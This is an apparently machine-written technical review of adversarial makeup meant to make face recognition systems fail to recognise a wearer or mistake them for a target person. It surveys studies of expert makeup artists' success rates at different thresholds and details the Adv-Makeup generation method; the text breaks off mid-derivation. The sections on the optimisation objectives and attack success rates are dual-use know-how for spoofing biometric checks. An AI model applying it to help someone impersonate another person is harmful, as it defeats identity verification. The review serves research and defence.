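# Adversarial makeup for impersonation and dodging of face recognition

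## How face recognition decides, and how makeup can change the decision

Adversarial makeup is makeup whose colours and placement someone has chosen, with the help of a face recognition model, to make a recognition system make a mistake about the wearer. In dodging, which papers on biometrics call concealment, the system fails to recognise the wearer. In impersonation, it mistakes the wearer for a particular other person, called the target. The subject is a small branch of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges them. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 methods from 2016 to 2024 that put something physical in front of the camera, and only five of them used makeup. The others used glasses, hats, masks and stickers, or infrared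 and visible light.

In much of the work on adversarial makeup, researchers digitally add the makeup to a photograph and give the edited file to a model. In a physical attack, someone has to reproduce the design on skin, and a camera then has to capture it in whatever light and from whatever angle the location allows. Wang and colleagues point out that both steps lose information. Attackers can also rarely study the target system while computing the makeup. How much these obstacles matter depends on how a recognition system decides.

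### From camera image to decision

A detector finds each face in the camera's picture and marks a few landmarks on it, usually five: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then shifts, turns and scales the face until the landmarks sit at fixed positions, and cuts away the rest of the picture. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes this sequence of detecting, aligning and cropping as the normal practice of deployed systems. The resulting image is small, for example 112 by 112 pixels in *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used way of training recognition models.

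A neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. ArcFace produces 512 of them. The network is trained only to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones to pictures of different people, and no single number has a plain meaning such as the distance between the eyes. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), which describes an early model of this kind from Google, scales every embedding to length one, and later models do the same. Each face is then a point on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions, and embeddings differ only in their direction from the centre.

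To compare two faces with embeddings $u$ and $v$, the system computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

For embeddings of length one, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers report distance instead, which carries the same information because the squared distance between two such embeddings equals 2 − 2cos(u,v).

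In the last step, the system compares the two faces' similarity score with a threshold. It declares them the same person if the score is above the threshold and different people if it is below. Verification needs one such comparison, between the face at the camera and a claimed identity, as when a traveller presents a passport. Identification searches for the face among many enrolled people. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes a surveillance system that returns the enrolled person with the highest similarity score, provided that the score passes the threshold.

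### Where the threshold sits

Operators usually choose the threshold by the errors it allows. The false match rate (FMR), which many papers call the false acceptance rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts:

$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{different-person pairs with similarity above }\tau}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers the FMR but also means rejecting more people who are who they claim to be. *HYDRO* (2026), a study of face anonymisation, lists thresholds for an ArcFace model. Converted from distances to similarities, they are 0.24 for one false match in 1,000 comparisons, 0.31 for one in 10,000 and 0.38 for one in 100,000.

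Studies of adversarial makeup mostly use an FMR of 1%, which is lenient. According to *Arc2Morph* (2026), a paper on blended passport photographs, the reference setting for electronic travel documents is 0.1%. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) use a high-security benchmark of one false match in a million, the rate at which the US standards institute NIST reports its verification tests. The lenient setting matters most in identification, where the chance of a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. If comparisons were independent, a stranger checked against 100 people at an FMR of 1% would match at least one of them about 63% of the time. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured this effect on a small scale. On one model, a threshold of 0.228 kept false matches to 1% for a single comparison, but the threshold had to rise to 0.322 when a match with any one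 of nine pictures was enough.

Studies in this literature repeatedly test four models. IR152 and IRSE50 are deep networks with a general image-recognition design and have 152 and 50 layers. MobileFace belongs to a family built for phones, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *MobileFaceNets*, kept under one million parameters and 4 megabytes. FaceNet follows the Google design and takes a picture 160 pixels square, larger than the other three use. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, set a threshold for each model at a nominal FMR of 1%. Many later papers reuse these thresholds, although on uncropped photographs they wrongly match well over 1% of pairs of different people. The table lists the thresholds beside the average similarity between different people, which Parlayıcı and colleagues measured on 500 aligned portraits.

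| Model | Threshold set in 2021 | Average similarity between different people |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.008 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.022 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.018 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.052 |

Strangers score close to zero on average on all four models, but the thresholds differ by more than a factor of two because the spread of those scores differs. FaceNet's scores for strangers spread more than twice as widely as IR152's, so it needs a higher threshold to reject the same share of strangers. A similarity score therefore means little without the name of the model; 0.35 is a match on IR152 but a clear rejection on FaceNet. Parlayıcı and colleagues date all four models to between 2016 and 2019, so they are also old by now.

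### Dodging and impersonation in three numbers

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and the threshold were 0.30. The wearer's enrolled photograph has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the target person's has (0, 1, 0), so the two people have a similarity of 0, as strangers typically do. The wearer walks past the camera without makeup, and the picture's embedding is (0.80, 0, 0.60). Its similarity to the wearer's enrolled photograph is 0.80, which is above the threshold, so the system recognises the wearer.

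Now the wearer puts on makeup computed to make their face resemble the target person's, and the embedding moves to (0.19, 0.24, 0.95). Its similarity to the wearer's own photograph drops to 0.19, below the threshold, so the dodge succeeds. Its similarity to the target person rises from 0 to 0.24, which is higher than its similarity to the wearer but still below the threshold, so the impersonation fails.

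Dodging is easier than impersonation because a dodger can land anywhere on the sphere outside the patch around their own photograph, while an impersonator must land inside one particular other patch. The FMR roughly measures the difference in size between these regions. If makeup had the same effect on the model as swapping in a random stranger's face, then at an FMR of 1% the wearer would escape recognition 99 times in 100 and pass for a given target once in 100. In identification, the impersonator must also match the target's photograph more closely than any other on the list, possibly including their own.

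Tests with other disguises gave similar results. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), volunteers wore computer-generated stickers on their faces. The study found impersonation harder than dodging because the system has to identify the wearer as one predetermined person. The success rate for impersonation was on average half as high when volunteers wore the stickers as when the stickers were edited into images. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) used a very large set of faces and concluded that an attacker can hardly imitate an arbitrary person without visibly changing the face. The result also depended on the age, race and gender of both the attacker and the target.

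Because the thresholds in the table are low, a change aimed precisely at the target person can make the wearer match the target well before the wearer stops matching their own pictures. On IR152, an impersonator whose score against the target starts near 0 has to gain only about 0.16, while a dodger whose pictures normally score, say, 0.60 against each other has to lose more than 0.40. In the toy example, an embedding of (0.50, 0.40, 0.77) would match both people at once.

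Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that face images altered to impersonate someone regularly still match the original person. They used the MobileFace model to compute faint pixel changes, not makeup, that made face images resemble a target person. On other models, the altered images passed for the target 25.6% of the time on average. The same images stopped matching the original person in only 2.2% of cases on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet, against 99.2% on MobileFace. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants makeup for privacy because, as *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out, a searcher who looks at the two best matches instead of one may still find the original person. Impersonation is harder than dodging for an undirected change of appearance, but successful impersonation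 doesn't prove successful dodging, so studies need to report the two separately.

### How an attacker computes the makeup

To produce the embedding they want, the attacker needs to know how a change of colour on the cheek or eyelid will move it, and their ability to work this out depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the attacked system's parameters and can calculate, for every pixel, which change would raise or lower the similarity. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters and can at most submit pictures and see the results, which a traveller facing an airport camera cannot do.

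Attackers usually get around this problem with a surrogate model, which they can inspect and use in place of the attacked system. They hope the makeup will transfer, meaning that makeup computed on the surrogate will also work on a system that wasn't used to compute it. Guetta and colleagues base this hope on the fact that models trained on different data for the same task are often fooled by the same altered inputs. Transfer can be very unreliable, however. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the dodging success rate was near 100% on the surrogate and near zero on one of the other models. Many makeup papers test transfer by rotating which model is attacked. Yin and colleagues, for example, computed their makeup on three of the four standard models and attacked the fourth, then repeated this until each model had been the one left out.

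Most of these methods solve some version of the same optimisation problem. Let $x$ be a photograph of the wearer, $p$ the makeup layer and $M$ a mask that equals 1 where makeup may go (the eyelids, for instance) and 0 elsewhere. The made-up image is

$$x_{\text{adv}}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. With $f$ for the network that produces embeddings, the attacker looks for the makeup that minimises

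$$L(p)=\lambda\,L_{\text{attack}}+L_{\text{natural}}.$$

For impersonation, with $x_t$ a photograph of the target person, the attack term is

$$L_{\text{attack}}=1-\cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x_t)\big),$$

which shrinks as the made-up face approaches the target. For dodging it is

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x)\big),$$

which shrinks as the face moves away from its owner. This follows the general scheme in the survey by Wang and colleagues, written here with cosine similarity. An attacker who wants both effects can add the two attack terms, but Zhou and colleagues found that they pull against each other, so that gains in one tend to cost success in the other.

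The term $L_{\text{natural}}$ keeps the result looking like makeup. It may penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, a visible seam at the edge of the mask, or any look that a second network can tell from real cosmetics. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ makes the makeup better at fooling the model but less natural in appearance. For designs meant to be worn, some researchers also average the attack term over many simulated conditions, such as different head angles and lighting, so that the solution does not depend on one exact picture.

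The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong decision. An impersonation attempt succeeds if the made-up image's similarity to the target person exceeds the threshold, and a dodging attempt succeeds if the image's similarity to the wearer falls below it. Yin and colleagues, for example, paired 100 faces with 10 target persons and counted successes over the 1,000 combinations. An ASR needs a baseline because both kinds of error also occur without makeup. At an FMR of 1%, about one pair of bare-faced strangers in a hundred matches, and a camera in a dim corridor will fail to recognize some bare faces.

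### Generated makeup

Adjusting pixels one at a time tends to produce coloured noise that no one could apply with a brush, so many researchers use an image generator to design the makeup. For years the usual choice was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the generated images look convincing. In Adv-Makeup, the generator draws eye shadow around the eyes, and the discriminator compares it with photographs of real made-up eyes. The attack term is added to the training objective so that the generator learns to produce eye shadow that looks plausible and also misleads the face recognition system.

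A related technique, makeup transfer, takes the makeup seen in one photograph and generates an image of another person wearing it. (This is unrelated to the transfer of an attack between models.) The technique originated in the beauty industry's virtual try-on tools. *MakeupAttack* (2024) reviews the main systems: BeautyGAN, which both adds and removes makeup; LADN, whose local discriminators each check a patch of the face for fine detail; and PSGAN, which handles differences in pose and expression between the two photographs. More recent methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. All of these methods are limited by their training photographs, and *Adv-TGD* (2026) notes that relying on large makeup datasets introduces demographic bias.

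### Why makeup

Computed patterns on glasses and hats came earlier and can work well, but the main appeal of makeup is that it is socially ordinary. A guard would question a printed patch on the forehead but not eye shadow. Guetta and colleagues add that checkpoints often ask people to take off hats and glasses before identification, while makeup stays on. Yin and colleagues chose the eyes because eye makeup is common, varied and easy to apply, and because recognition models get much of their information from the eye region. Most of the interest has been in impersonation, as *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) observes, although the same methods could protect privacy.

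Wang and colleagues judge that makeup escapes human notice better than accessories or stickers, but that it is harder and more expensive to apply and less consistent from one occasion to the next. A printer can reproduce a pattern on a pair of glasses the same way every time, but a person can't apply makeup that consistently. Makeup can also disturb recognition even when no computation went into its design. Earlier studies reviewed by Guetta and colleagues used faces from YouTube makeup tutorials, which were not intended to fool recognition systems, and found that the makeup made these systems perform worse.

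## Impersonation and concealment by skilled makeup artists without optimisation

Researchers need to know what ordinary and expert makeup can do without optimisation before they credit a computed design with an effect. Everyday cosmetics now have little effect on face recognition when the photograph is clear, but the best celebrity imitations on the internet have fooled good systems most of the time.

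### Everyday makeup

The first systematic study, in 2012, drew on YMU (YouTube Makeup), a collection of pictures from online tutorials. According to West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset*, the full collection has 604 pictures of 151 white women, usually two of each woman before makeup and two after. The makeup ranges from subtle to heavy and mainly changes the eyes. A second collection, VMU (Virtual Makeup), contains photographs of 51 women and three digitally altered copies of each photograph, one with lipstick, one with eye makeup and one with a full makeover.

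SPIE Newsroom's *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (2013) summarises the experiment on YMU. The researchers tested four recognition programs on pictures of 99 women, comparing bare faces with bare faces, made-up faces with made-up faces, and made-up faces with bare ones. The one commercial program's errors were substantially higher in the mixed comparison than in the other two. Eye makeup had the largest effect. The women wore makeup to look good, not to deceive a machine, unlike the wearers of CV Dazzle, a 2010 camouflage project against face detection.

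*Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) reports error rates for one of the programs. Makeup raised its equal error rate on YMU from 3.78% to 15.89%. The equal error rate is the share of same-person pairs a system wrongly rejects when its threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts an equal share of different-person pairs. Some of the women in YMU also changed their hair or expression between pictures, so makeup may not account for the whole increase. On VMU, the same program's rate was between 2.90% and 5.44%, depending on the kind of makeup.

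That program compared hand-designed descriptions of texture, a technique that neural networks have since replaced. By 2018, a network designed to handle makeup had an equal error rate of 4.28% on made-up faces from YMU. The same overview covers a study in which similar makeup in both pictures made identification more accurate. Recognition suffers when the makeup differs between the two pictures, so a woman who wears the same makeup in her passport photograph and at the gate may have no problem.

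### Imitating celebrities

In *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup*, Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues (2017) moved from studying everyday makeup to studying makeup used to imitate another person. Their dataset, MIFS (Makeup Induced Face Spoofing), contains 107 transformations from YouTube tutorials in which women made themselves up as celebrities. Each includes two pictures of the woman before the makeup, two after, and two of the celebrity. The women were performing for human viewers and used far more makeup than people normally wear. They changed their complexion with foundation, used dark and light tones to suggest a different bone structure, and redrew their mouth and eyes with pencils.

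Chen and colleagues compared the pictures using a commercial system and VGG-Face, an early neural network. On the commercial system, the women's similarity to their celebrities ranged from 0.03 to 0.61 before makeup and from 0.13 to 0.77 after. The researchers then mixed the celebrities' pictures with 13,120 others and searched for the best matches to the women. One woman imitated two targets, and each time her makeup moved the target to first place, from 734th in one case and 1,880th in the other. Another woman's target dropped from 745th place to 1,331st when she put on the makeup.

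The study did not report success rates at a fixed threshold. It used an index instead:

$$SI_1=1-\min_{i,j}\left|\phi(A_i,T_j)-\phi(T_1,T_2)\right|$$

Here $\phi$ is the similarity score, $A_i$ are the pictures of the made-up woman and $T_j$ are those of the celebrity. The index is close to 1 when the woman resembles the celebrity about as much as the celebrity's two pictures resemble each other. The index is a poor guide to what a system would decide. If bad lighting lowers the similarity between the celebrity's own pictures to 0.2, an imitator who also scores 0.2 gets an index of 1, although a system with a threshold of 0.3 would reject both.

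Later studies did set thresholds. *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues, 2021) gave the earlier success rates on MIFS as about 8% at an FMR of 0.1% and 30% at 1%. One of the two studies it summarised, *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020), reported lower rates. It made 428 comparisons between made-up women and their targets on a commercial system, which matched them in 6.3% of comparisons at an FMR of 0.1%, 17.1% at 1% and none at 0.001%. Researchers set each threshold by comparing images of different people, and a different set of people can give a different threshold for the same nominal FMR, which may explain part of the gap.

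MIFS is a biased test of what makeup can do. Chen and colleagues helped the imitators by looking for celebrity photographs that resembled the made-up face. On the other hand, these were not necessarily the photographs the women had worked from, and some women probably worked from memory.

### The work of skilled artists

Drozdowski and colleagues thought that such collections had led researchers to underestimate makeup. They searched the internet by hand for work by makeup artists who appeared highly skilled, and used only high-definition video. They discarded frames that were blurred or showed a partly covered face, an extreme expression or a head turned far to the side.

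The collection has three parts. For everyday makeup, it pairs 366 made-up pictures with 33 bare-faced ones. For concealment, it pairs 88 made-up pictures with 41 of the same artists' bare faces. For impersonation, it pairs 54 made-up pictures with 54 pictures of the people the artists were imitating. Both the concealment and impersonation pictures come from posts in which artists show how to look like someone else. "Concealment" therefore refers to the comparison with the artist's own face, and the artists were not necessarily trying to hide their identity.

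The researchers tested the pictures on ArcFace and an unnamed commercial system. They set the thresholds using about five million comparisons between different people in FRGCv2, a standard research collection of face photographs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which everyday makeup caused a wrong rejection, concealment succeeded or impersonation succeeded.

| FMR | Everyday, ArcFace | Everyday, commercial | Concealment, ArcFace | Concealment, commercial | Impersonation, ArcFace | Impersonation, commercial |
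|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 70.9 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 37.3 | 53.7 |
| 0.001% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 9.8 | 20.4 |

At an FMR of 0.1%, which the EU border agency Frontex recommends for several uses, the artists passed for their targets in more than two-thirds of comparisons on both systems. The earlier rate on MIFS was about 8%. At an FMR of 1%, the usual setting in studies of computed makeup, they succeeded about nine times in ten. Without makeup, the artists scored no higher against their targets than strangers normally do, so about one attempt in a thousand should succeed at 0.1%.

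Everyday makeup had little effect at the 0.1% setting, where ArcFace made two wrong rejections in 366 comparisons and the commercial system made four in 361. At the strictest setting, both systems rejected about 7% of women in everyday makeup, compared with 0.5% or less of people in the ordinary reference photographs. These conditions favoured recognition, because each woman's bare-faced picture and up to 20 made-up ones came from the same video, so the camera and her age were the same. A passport photograph may be years old, and a surveillance camera captures far less detail than a high-definition close-up. In a live test by Guetta and colleagues, random everyday-style makeup reduced the share of frames in which a system recognised the wearer from 47.57% to 33.73%.

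### Why a stricter threshold helps one attack and hurts the other

A stricter threshold made impersonation much harder and concealment easier, because an impersonator needs a score above the threshold, while someone concealing their identity needs one below it.

The size of the change depends on where the scores lie relative to the thresholds. Drozdowski and colleagues rescaled ArcFace's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the values are not comparable with the cosine similarities in the previous section. Two strangers scored 0.17 on average, and two ordinary pictures of the same person scored 0.67. With makeup on, the artists scored 0.36 against their targets and 0.30 against their own bare faces. Both scores fall between the averages for strangers and for the same person, and the four thresholds lie in that range too.

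At an FMR of 1%, ArcFace accepted 90% of the impersonations, but it still matched the made-up face with the artist's own in 59% of the concealment comparisons. At an FMR of 0.001%, these figures fell to 10% and 4%, so most of the made-up faces matched neither the target nor the artist.

The commercial system's scores for concealment were more spread out, with an average of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Many artists' scores against themselves were already as low as scores between strangers, so 71% escaped recognition even at the most lenient threshold, and raising it made less difference.

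The best threshold therefore depends on which attack matters more to the operator. At a locked door, a strict threshold keeps out most impersonators but also turns away more employees who wear makeup. In a surveillance system that searches for wanted people, the same threshold would miss almost all of these artists.

### Skill, resemblance and selection

Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that the artist's skill matters much more than any initial resemblance to the target. When they plotted the similarity between artist and target before makeup against that after it, initial resemblance did not appear necessary for success. Some artists successfully imitated people of the other sex or of a very different age. However, both systems still recognised one artist despite different hair and heavy makeup that covered the whole face and changed the apparent shape of the upper lip.

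A comparison with face paint also suggests that the amount of colour on the skin does not explain the makeup artists' results. In *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of pictures of people with and without facial tattoos or paint. At an FMR of 0.1%, ArcFace failed to match 13.2% of faces with more than two-thirds of their area covered, and a commercial system failed on 10.0%. Including pictures that the systems could not process raises these rates to about 31% and 20%, which are still less than half the concealment rate that the makeup artists reached at the same setting. When tattoos or paint covered less than a third of the face, neither system failed to match anyone.

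The claim about resemblance is less secure. Earlier work that Drozdowski and colleagues cite found that impersonation succeeds more often when the two people share traits such as sex, age, eye distance and forehead height. Chen and colleagues also concluded that success depends on both faces. The disagreement may come from which pictures the artists chose to post online. An artist who looks nothing like the target will probably post the result only if the makeup works extremely well, whereas one who already looks similar can post a less skilful attempt. Among the posted pictures, greater skill would then compensate for lower resemblance, and resemblance could appear unimportant even if it helps a great deal.

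The same selection affects the success rates. Artists have good reason to publish their best transformations and delete the rest, and Drozdowski and colleagues looked for the most skilled among them. They had no separate measure of skill, such as ratings by other artists, so we can't tell from their data whether an artist is skilled or posts only lucky results. The 69% success rate is for published showpieces, so it is weak evidence of how often a skilled artist would succeed with a target that someone else had chosen.

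The sample is also small. All 54 impersonations are paired with only seven bare-faced pictures, so a handful of artists probably produced them. The 68.6% rate on ArcFace represents 35 successes in 51 comparisons. Even if all 51 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 55% to 80%, and several attempts by the same artist are not independent. The 9.8% rate at the strictest setting represents five successes, with an interval of about 4% to 21%. The results still support the conclusion that expert makeup can defeat a system at 0.1%, but the exact rate is too uncertain to be a strong benchmark for computed designs.

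The choice of target picture also favoured the artists. The researchers took it from the same source as the artist's pictures, and an artist who copies a particular photograph can also copy its expression, hairstyle and lighting. A border gate would compare the artist with the target's passport photograph, which the artist may never have seen. The study did not test the made-up faces against other pictures of the same targets, so it is unclear how much of the similarity was to the person and how much to the photograph.

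Editing may also account for part of the effect in some of the pictures. Drozdowski and colleagues describe checking sharpness and pose, but mention no check for retouching. In their 2019 overview, Rathgeb and colleagues point out that common phone apps can slim cheeks and enlarge eyes. One study they review found that heavy digital beautification raised a commercial system's equal error rate from about zero to 17%. An ordinary beauty filter could therefore inflate the concealment figures. It would be less likely to make the artist look like a particular celebrity, unless the artist edited the picture for that purpose. Researchers can get the pictures on request from Hochschule Darmstadt's *HDA Facial Makeup Presentation Attack Database* and look for signs of editing.

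Makeup that professionals applied for researchers gives a partial check on this selection. In a study that Drozdowski and colleagues summarise, professional artists made people look much older, and the similarity between their made-up and bare faces fell by about 15%. For the artists from the internet, the similarity between made-up and bare faces was less than half the usual similarity between two pictures of one person. This shows that professional makeup need not have such a large effect. It does not prove that the online pictures exaggerate, because the two studies used different systems and scales, and looking older is a different aim from looking like someone else.

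Makeup impersonation has worked at least once in front of a real camera, not just in edited pictures. At a spoofing contest in 2013, a female researcher successfully used makeup to impersonate a man, but one success against a 2013 system doesn't establish a success rate. In more recent live tests, makeup designed without a model has mostly served as a control. *Adversarial Camouflage* found that a random face pattern had little effect on recognition, but that result doesn't show what an expert could do.

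### Newer collections and systems

Taraghi, Aghaei and Ebrahimi Moghaddam (2026), in *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, assembled a much larger collection of expert disguises, with 853 pictures of 635 people from the web and from professional makeup artists' public Instagram pages. About half of the people are Iranian. Some of the disguises use latex or silicone, which can change the shape of a face, while cosmetics only change how its shape appears. The study measures how well software detects the disguises, not whether they fool a recognition system, so it leaves open whether the success rates from 2021 hold for a broader group of artists. A recognition test on these pictures would also have the same selection problem, because they again come from public posts.

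The systems that Drozdowski and colleagues tested, an ArcFace model and a commercial product, are also at least five years old. *AIFR* (2026) describes a method for recognising people in portraits to which a diffusion model has added makeup. The method keeps the thresholds from unaltered pictures and improves matching between pictures of the same person without substantially changing the scores between different people. If this carries over to real cosmetics, it would make concealment harder. It would do less against impersonation, where the system has to distinguish the target from someone who resembles them.

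## Adv-Makeup: generated eye shadow worn as a temporary tattoo

The makeup artists in those collections judged their work by eye. Zhu, Lu and Chiang (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples By Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition*, were the first to use a recognition model to shape the makeup. They used a GAN to add eye makeup to photographs of faces, together with pixel noise that misled the model. The output was an edited image file, so the makeup could not be worn.

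Pixel noise can't be worn as makeup because it changes from one pixel to the next. In a crop 112 pixels wide, each pixel covers one to two millimetres of skin, so the wearer would have to place hundreds of dots around the eyes, each in its own shade. The camera would then lose much of the pattern. *ImU*, a later study of makeup for impersonation by An, Yao and colleagues, notes that cameras usually fail to capture sharp changes of colour. Blur and rescaling also average neighbouring pixels. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging over three-by-three blocks cuts its strength to a third, while a broad patch of eye shadow stays almost unchanged.

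Two years later, researchers at Tencent's Youtu Lab, Fudan University and the University of Texas at Dallas tried to compute eye makeup that a person could wear. In *Adv-Makeup*, they criticise the existing digital and wearable attacks. Digital attacks often spread noise over the entire picture, including the background, which a person in front of a camera doesn't control. Wearable attacks, such as glasses with printed frames or a sticker on a hat, were easy to notice, and most needed access to the attacked system's internals. The researchers concentrated on impersonation.

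### Generating the eye shadow

The method starts with a photograph of the attacker without makeup, $I_s$. Software aligns the face and uses the landmarks around the eyes to draw a mask $M$, which equals 1 where eye shadow may go and 0 elsewhere. The generator $G$ receives only the eye region, $O_s$, and returns a version with eye shadow, $\hat O_s=G(O_s)$. The program keeps the new pixels only inside the mask and puts the eye region back into the photograph, producing the final image $\hat I_s$. The generator is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the compressed stage. The researchers based it on LADN, a makeup transfer system with local discriminators.

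To teach the generator what eye shadow looks like, they took 198 photographs of people with eye makeup from the picture collection released with LADN. The discriminator $D$ receives eye regions $O_m$ from these photographs as well as generated ones, and estimates the probability that a region shows real makeup. The two networks have opposing losses, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training pictures:

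$$L_{\text{dis}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(O_m)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(O_s))\big)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(O_s))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator's loss falls when it gives real makeup a high probability of being real and generated makeup a low one. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator gives generated makeup a higher probability of being real. A generated eye region contributes about −0.1 to the generator's loss if the discriminator gives it a 10% chance of being real, and about −2.3 if that chance is 90%.

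The eye shadow only has to look as if it belonged in the collection. Neither loss requires the generator to copy the makeup in a particular photograph, so it can vary the colours and shapes to mislead the recognition model. The target person affects the generator only through the attack loss during training. The generator doesn't receive a picture of them, so the attacker needs to train a new one for each person they want to imitate.

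### Blending it into the face

A generated eye region pasted straight into a photograph tends to leave a visible border, and its colours may not suit the rest of the face. The researchers added three losses to correct this. One of them acts on the steps in brightness between neighbouring pixels, written here as $\nabla$:

$$L_{\text{grad}}=\big\|\nabla I_s\odot(1-M^*)+\nabla h(\hat O_s)\odot M^*-\nabla \hat I_s\big\|_2^2$$

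$M^*$ is the mask extended to the size of the whole photograph, and $h$ places the generated eye region on an otherwise empty image of that size. The steps in the finished picture should match those in the original photograph outside the mask and those in the generated eye shadow inside it. If the skin just outside the mask has a brightness of 180 and the eye shadow begins at 130, the finished picture contains a step of 50 at the border that belongs to neither the face nor the makeup. The loss squares the difference, so this step adds a large penalty. If the eye shadow fades out towards the border, both the step and the penalty shrink. Since the loss depends only on steps, the eye shadow as a whole can become lighter or darker to suit the skin.

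The other two losses use VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. At each layer $p$, VGG16 turns a picture into a table of activations $A_p$, with a row for each of $N_p$ visual features and a column for each of $M_p$ positions. An early feature might respond to edges in a certain direction, for instance. The content loss compares these tables for the finished picture and the bare-faced photograph, within the mask:

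$$L_{\text{cont}}=\sum_p \frac{w_p}{2N_pM_p}\,\big\|\big(A_p[\hat I_s]-A_p[I_s]\big)\odot M^*\big\|^2$$

This keeps structures such as the crease of the eyelid and the corner of the eye where they were. The style loss ignores position and compares which features tend to occur together. The Gram matrix $B_p=A_pA_p^{\mathsf T}$ records this:

$$L_{\text{style}}=\sum_p \frac{v_p}{2N_p^2}\,\big\|B_p[\hat I_s]-B_p[I_s]\big\|^2$$

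It makes the texture and colouring of the image with makeup more like those of the original photograph. In both formulas, $w_p$ and $v_p$ are the layer weights.

A generator that added no makeup would bring all three blending losses to roughly zero. The discriminator and the attack loss penalize this, because a bare eyelid doesn't look made up and a bare face doesn't resemble the target. The finished eye shadow is therefore a compromise between blending into the wearer's skin, looking like makeup, and making the wearer resemble the target to the recognition model. The researchers gave each blending loss a weight of 0.1, and the realism and attack losses a weight of 1, but these weights alone don't show which loss dominates because the losses naturally differ in size.

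### Training on some surrogates and testing on another

The attack in Adv-Makeup uses the impersonation loss described in the first section. If this loss is computed on a single surrogate model, the generator can exploit oddities that other models don't share. The usual remedy is ensemble training, which minimizes the summed losses on several surrogates. The researchers accept that this improves transfer considerably, but argue that the makeup can still fit the known models too closely and fail on an unknown one.

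Adv-Makeup instead uses meta-learning, a group of methods that train a network partly on how well it performs after a trial round of learning. Each training step holds back one of the $L$ surrogates at random for testing and uses the other $L-1$ for the trial round. The experiments use three surrogates, so two serve for the trial and one for the test. The attack targets a fourth model that is not used in training.

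Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the generator, $\hat I_s(\theta)$ the finished picture it produces with them, and $I_t$ a photograph of the target person. The loss on each of the trial models $F_1,\dots,F_{L-1}$ is

$$T^i_{\text{tr}}(\theta)=1-\cos\big(F_i(I_t),F_i(\hat I_s(\theta))\big).$$

The program takes one step that would reduce this loss, which produces a trial copy of the generator:

$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha_1\nabla_\theta T^i_{\text{tr}}(\theta)$$

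Here $\nabla_\theta$ means the derivative with respect to the generator's parameters, not a step between pixels. Each trial copy is slightly better at fooling one surrogate. The program then measures how well the copy's eye shadow works on the surrogate it held back, $F_L$:

$$T^i_{\text{te}}(\theta'_i)=1-\cos\big(F_L(I_t),F_L(\hat I_s(\theta'_i))\big)$$

Finally, it returns to the original parameters and updates them using both results, along with the losses for realism and blending:

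$$\theta''=\theta-\alpha_1\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\nabla_\theta\big(T^i_{\text{tr}}(\theta)+T^i_{\text{te}}(\theta'_i)\big)-\alpha_2\nabla_\theta L_{\text{gen}}-\beta_1\nabla_\theta L_{\text{grad}}-\beta_2\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cont}}-\beta_3\nabla_\theta L_{\text{style}}$$

The next step starts from $\theta''$ with a new random choice of the surrogate to hold back.

If the program measured both attack losses at the same $\theta$, this would amount to ensemble training with uneven weights. What makes it different is that the test uses the trial copy. For a small trial step, a first-order approximation gives

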